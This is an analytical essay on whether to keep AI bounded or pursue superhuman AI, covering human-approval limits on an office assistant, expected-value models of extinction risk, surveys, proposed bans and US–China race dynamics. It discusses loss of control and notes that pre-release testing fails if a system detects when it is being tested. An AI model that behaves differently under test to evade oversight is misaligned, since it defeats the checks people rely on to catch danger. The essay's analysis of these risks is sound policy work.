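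To see why responsibility matters, suppose approving emails takes the office manager 40 minutes a day, at a cost of $20. Approval prevents one serious leak every 1,000 working days, and a leak does $50,000 of damage, so approval is worth $50 a day. A company that bears the whole loss should keep it. But if four-fifths of the loss falls on customers who can't recover it, approval is worth only $10 a day to the company, which will save money by dropping it.

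Most of these cases share visible harm, few producers and clear responsibility. AI assistants share them only in part.

| Case | Is the harm visible? | Are there few producers? | Is it clear who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, a crash is public | Yes | Yes, mainly the airline and the manufacturer |
| New medicines | Usually, though it can take years | Fairly few | Yes, the company that sells the drug |
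| Robotaxis | Yes, on public roads | Yes | Mostly, the company with the permit |
| Legal filings | Often, because opponents look for mistakes | No | Yes, the lawyer who signs |
| Assistants run by a large company | Often not | Few leading developers, many firms building on them | Disputed between developer, business and user |
| Agents built on downloaded models | Often not | No | Whoever runs the agent, if anyone can find them |

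Visibility is the hardest of these to provide. A supplier who learns from a careless email the most a company would pay has no reason to mention it, and a person who takes mediocre advice about a care home may never learn that there was a better one. Rules could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to report serious incidents, which would help with errors that leave a trace.

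Responsibility is easier to assign. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Legal filings also suggest that responsibility can be assigned even in an industry with many producers, if each user has a professional license that can be revoked. That could work for assistants in law, medicine or accounting, but it would do little about an anonymous person running an altered model at home.

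### Which limits would last

Some of the office assistant's limits would probably last longer than others. The rule that the manager must approve outgoing emails looks the most likely to be dropped, since it takes the manager's time every day and seldom seems to catch anything. The company might first exempt emails to regular suppliers and then all the rest. The $2,000 daily cap causes no trouble until a $3,000 invoice arrives, when someone may raise it and forget to lower it again. The bank's 24-hour hold is more likely to last, because most bills aren't due for weeks, so the delay does little harm, and neither the assistant nor the manager can switch it off.

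Designers who want an assistant to stay bounded should therefore rely as little as possible on a person's patience. They can require human approval only for the few actions that are high-stakes and hard to reverse, let fast software check the rest, and have a bank or another institution that is liable for losses enforce the most important limits. This would protect the company from most of its own assistant's mistakes, but it would protect other people less well, because a rival can still run an agent without these limits, and governments competing for an advantage may encourage it to.

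## How to choose while the facts are uncertain

Nobody knows how likely general superhuman AI is to end in catastrophe, but a simple comparison shows what would have to be true for it to be worth building. Let S be the value of success, B the value of staying with bounded AI, and p the chance that an attempt at superhuman AI ends in a catastrophe worth nothing. The attempt has an expected value of (1 − p)S, which is more than B only when

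$$p < 1 - \frac{B}{S}$$

If bounded AI would give people half the value of a successful general superhuman AI, trying to build the superhuman AI is worthwhile at any risk of failure below 50 percent. If bounded AI would give them nine-tenths of that value, the limit is 10 percent.

People can also wait before building general superhuman AI. Suppose ten more years of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent, but the delay would reduce the value of success, S, by 3 percent. Building now is worth 0.90 of S, and waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.931 of S, so waiting is better. But if the research only cut the risk to 8 percent, waiting would be worth 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.892 of S, slightly less than building now.

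### The inputs people dispute

Public arguments mostly concern p, which Alexander puts at between one in five and one in three and Pinker thinks nobody can estimate. The ratio of B to S matters just as much, because people who agree on p can still make opposite choices. Someone who agrees with Aguirre that tools can provide almost everything people want might set B at 95 percent of S, and should then refuse even a 6 percent risk. Someone dying of a disease that only a superhuman system could cure in time might set B near zero and accept almost any risk.

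The bounded path also has risks, such as misuse. If it has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a B of 0.9 falls to 0.855, and the acceptable risk from superhuman AI rises from 10 percent to 14.5 percent.

The effect of waiting is perhaps the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on how quickly safety research progresses and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

### Jones on growth and extinction

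In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Jones counts death as zero and estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. If c is consumption compared with today's, well-being is then

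$$u(c) = 6 + \ln c$$

If well-being starts at 6, a year of AI adds about 0.1 and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, an expected loss of 0.06, so it is worthwhile. It stays worthwhile until well-being reaches 10, when the expected loss is also 0.1. That takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which is more than the gain of 0.1, so they shouldn't start.

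When γ is 2, the formula becomes

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Well-being today is still 6, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. With this limit, even at a risk of 1 percent a year, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. A person who already has enough food and a warm home has a lot to lose and much less to gain from another doubling of income.

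Jones's second model has a single risk at the start and assumes ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

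In the simple comparison, unlimited consumption raises well-being from 6 to 7, so if nothing else changed, B/S would be 6/7 and the limit would be about 14 percent. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which halves the limit to 7.1 percent.

Longer lives raise the limit so much because they add years instead of making each year richer, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

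This result favors superhuman AI only if bounded AI couldn't lengthen lives too. Suppose γ is 2 and superhuman AI would bring both fast growth and the lower death rate. If bounded medical AI could also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent. If bounded AI achieved half of that reduction, the acceptable risk would be about 18 percent. The choice therefore depends more on what specialized systems can do for medicine than on how much faster superhuman AI would make the economy grow.

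The model also suggests that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. With γ at 2, a person with average American consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice that consumption up to 0.8 percent.

Jones leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Two papers by Bostrom address these points and support opposite conclusions.

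### Bostrom on future people and people now alive

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if we care about everyone who might ever live, safety matters far more than speed. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, about the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than one in 100 million.

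The argument depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist, which many philosophers reject. It also depends on the delay ending. A pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 4 percent would do more harm than good if it had a 7 percent chance of becoming permanent, because 0.96 × 0.93 is less than 0.90.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, the average would be about 1,400 years. In the simple comparison, B/S is then 40/1,400, and the attempt increases life expectancy at any risk of extinction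 below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation assumes a choice between now and never. To find the best delay, Bostrom balances deaths during the wait against the reduction in risk. With every year of life counted equally, his formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year | 10% each year | 50% each year |
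|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to justify going ahead. When it is very slow, people die during the wait, and the delay adds little safety unless the risk was extremely high to begin with.

These delays are probably too short, because the formula uses a death rate of one person in 40 each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about one in 130, since most people with 40 years left won't die in the next few. With that rate, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if the calculation includes the aging of today's population.

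Bostrom also considers versions in which people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with the life they have, and both usually lengthen the delay. In another version, safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on someone being able to pause then and on tests that reveal the danger, so it works less well if the system can detect when researchers are testing it.

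*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong criticism. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers in a forum discussion objected that counting only the life-years of people now alive ignores how much those people care about their children and about whether humanity continues. One pointed out that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such an outcome is as bad as success is good, and it replaces extinction in the simple comparison, the acceptable risk is halved.

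Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He had already done the same for future generations, and he thinks a more plausible view might combine several. That is a fair defense of the exercise, but it means the 97 percent figure is not a recommendation. Together, the two papers show that the right amount of caution depends heavily on whose lives we count, and no discovery about AI will settle whose lives we should count.

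### Whether to build bounded AI first

One reason to start with bounded AI is that people can still build superhuman systems later, but they can't go back to bounded ones after losing control of a superhuman system.

This flexibility can be valuable even to someone who expects superhuman AI to be worth building eventually. Suppose success with superhuman AI is worth 1, catastrophe 0, and bounded AI 0.9. Suppose also that superhuman AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or dangerous, with a 30 percent risk. Building it now is worth 0.84 on average, and never building it is worth 0.90. If people instead use bounded AI until they learn which case they are in, and waiting reduces the value of success by 3 percent, they can build superhuman AI in the safe case, which is worth about 0.95, and keep bounded AI in the dangerous case, which is worth 0.90. The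 average is about 0.925, which is better than either fixed choice.

The example depends on people learning something while they wait and on bounded AI being a good substitute for superhuman AI. If people learned nothing, waiting would be no better than never building superhuman AI. If bounded AI were worth only 0.3, people would build superhuman AI in both cases, and waiting would be worth about 0.81, less than the 0.84 from starting now.

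A serious objection to delaying superhuman AI is that people will die whom it would have saved, though this applies only to those whom bounded AI wouldn't save. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years without AGI, he says, they might reasonably put off AGI for 50 years. The risk of death during that wait would be about the same as during less than ten years today. Replying to readers, he also said that AI short of superintelligence might help speed up research on aging. Supporters of bounded AI therefore have good reason to put medical research first. If AlphaFold is a guide, though, it will take a long time for good predictions to lengthen lives.

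Limits might also become permanent. Bostrom writes that whenever the date for going ahead arrives, people might think "not today". The officials in charge might always belong to a generation healthy enough to prefer waiting, even as the people who first chose to wait grow old and die. A permanent limit would be a disaster if bounded AI is worth 0.3, but only a modest loss if it is worth 0.9. A law could reduce this danger by expiring unless legislators renew it, or by stating what evidence would end the restriction.

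Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Exemptions for national security could move the work into the military, and computers could keep improving during the ban, so that AI would advance suddenly once it ended. Building bounded AI first avoids some of these problems because people keep using AI and learning from it. However, most assistants now come from general models, so the companies building them would keep much of what they need to build something less limited.

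The least careful developer may be the biggest problem. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which many groups could each take a risky step, and the group that most underestimates the risk takes it and exposes everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 65 percent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few could have afforded today's largest models.

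In the example where bounded AI is worth 0.9, suppose a careless rival might build superhuman AI while the careful developer waits, and that this AI would have a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe. If the chance that the rival builds it is one in five, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.84, the same as building now. If the chance is higher, waiting has a worse expected result than building now. Starting with bounded AI is therefore a good policy for a world that can enforce it, but a much weaker one for a single company or country acting alone.

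### What researchers and the public want

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field by 24 experienced researchers, with a survey of 475 people. Of the respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in universities, 19 percent were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies, so the figures on AGI may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

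In the survey, 77 percent of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, a result that van der Weij highlights in a forum post. Respondents could choose this option without favoring bounded AI, since they could think AGI itself has an acceptable balance. Seventy percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Most respondents apparently wanted development to continue, with more care and more public control.

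The survey's best-known result is that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The literal claim may still be true, because progress since then hasn't come from scale alone, but it was a poor guide to how far AI was about to get. The report said that reasoning models struggled with long-term planning and couldn't learn continuously. Models still learn little from doing a job, but agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who chose a policy in 2025 because AGI seemed far away should reconsider it.

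The American public is more worried than the laboratories. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64 percent wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either at all or until developers had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

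The Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and it left the possible harms of a delay out of its poll question. People might answer differently if asked about a delay that made a cure arrive ten years later. Even so, an opposing group would have to word the question very differently to raise the 5 percent to a majority.

### Proposed bans and agreements

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed the statement. Other signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

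The statement is a version of "bounded AI first", because it sets conditions for ending the ban. But it doesn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached consensus. If consensus required nine in ten researchers to agree, a stubborn minority could keep the ban in place forever, which is the outcome Bostrom fears.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that it would cover systems people already use. Any such law faces this difficulty, because to act in time it must cover early signs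 of superintelligence, which useful products may also show. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That would be easier to define, but AI already does so much of the laboratories' research that lawmakers would have to decide how much to allow.

The British government has proposed an agreement on principles instead. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

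The compact would limit how AI operates more than how capable AI is, so it could apply to both an office assistant and a superhuman system. Governments may find it easier to sign than a ban because it doesn't require them to give anything up yet. For the same reason, it may change little unless they agree on what counts as control and let inspectors check for it.

### The race between states

Agreements are hard to reach partly because governments fear losing a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would expose each country to three dangers: its rival might win, the contest might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. A government that worries only about its rival winning has a reason to hurry, but hurrying makes war and loss of control more likely.

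War could start in several ways. AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies once counted missiles, so both sides might expect to win. If one country's systems began to improve themselves rapidly, the other might attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but careless development more likely.

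Some people conclude that the United States should race so that it has time for safety later. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the country could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause in this way, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart. A four-month lead allows only four months of safety work, and the leader may have skipped more safety work than that to get ahead.

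Whether a race makes sense for a country depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose each of two countries values the outcomes like this, with the chance of catastrophe already included:

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 90 | 16 |
| We race | 80 | 42 |

We do better by matching the rival's choice, whether it waits or races. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if we are at least 72 percent sure that the rival will wait too. Two countries that would both prefer to wait could end up racing because neither trusts the other.

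Beliefs about China matter a great deal here. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they cite research that traces the idea mostly to people and companies in the United States. They also note that the US government has loosened some limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. This evidence isn't conclusive, since China could have a secret program. But if American leaders act as though the race has already begun, they may persuade China to join it.

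Inspections could provide some of the missing confidence. Large data centers are hard to hide, and Bostrom suggests that the two countries could suspend big training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their largest centers are idle. Rendall and colleagues expect inspection to become harder as better methods let developers do more with ordinary hardware, so an agreement based on counting chips may be only temporary.

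Even without an agreement, each country would benefit if its rival kept control of its own AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly recommend sharing alignment methods. However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post, warns that people who care mainly about their own survival may take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. So a government that had held back only because it feared losing control might go ahead once it had better safety methods, even if the remaining risk was too high for everyone else.
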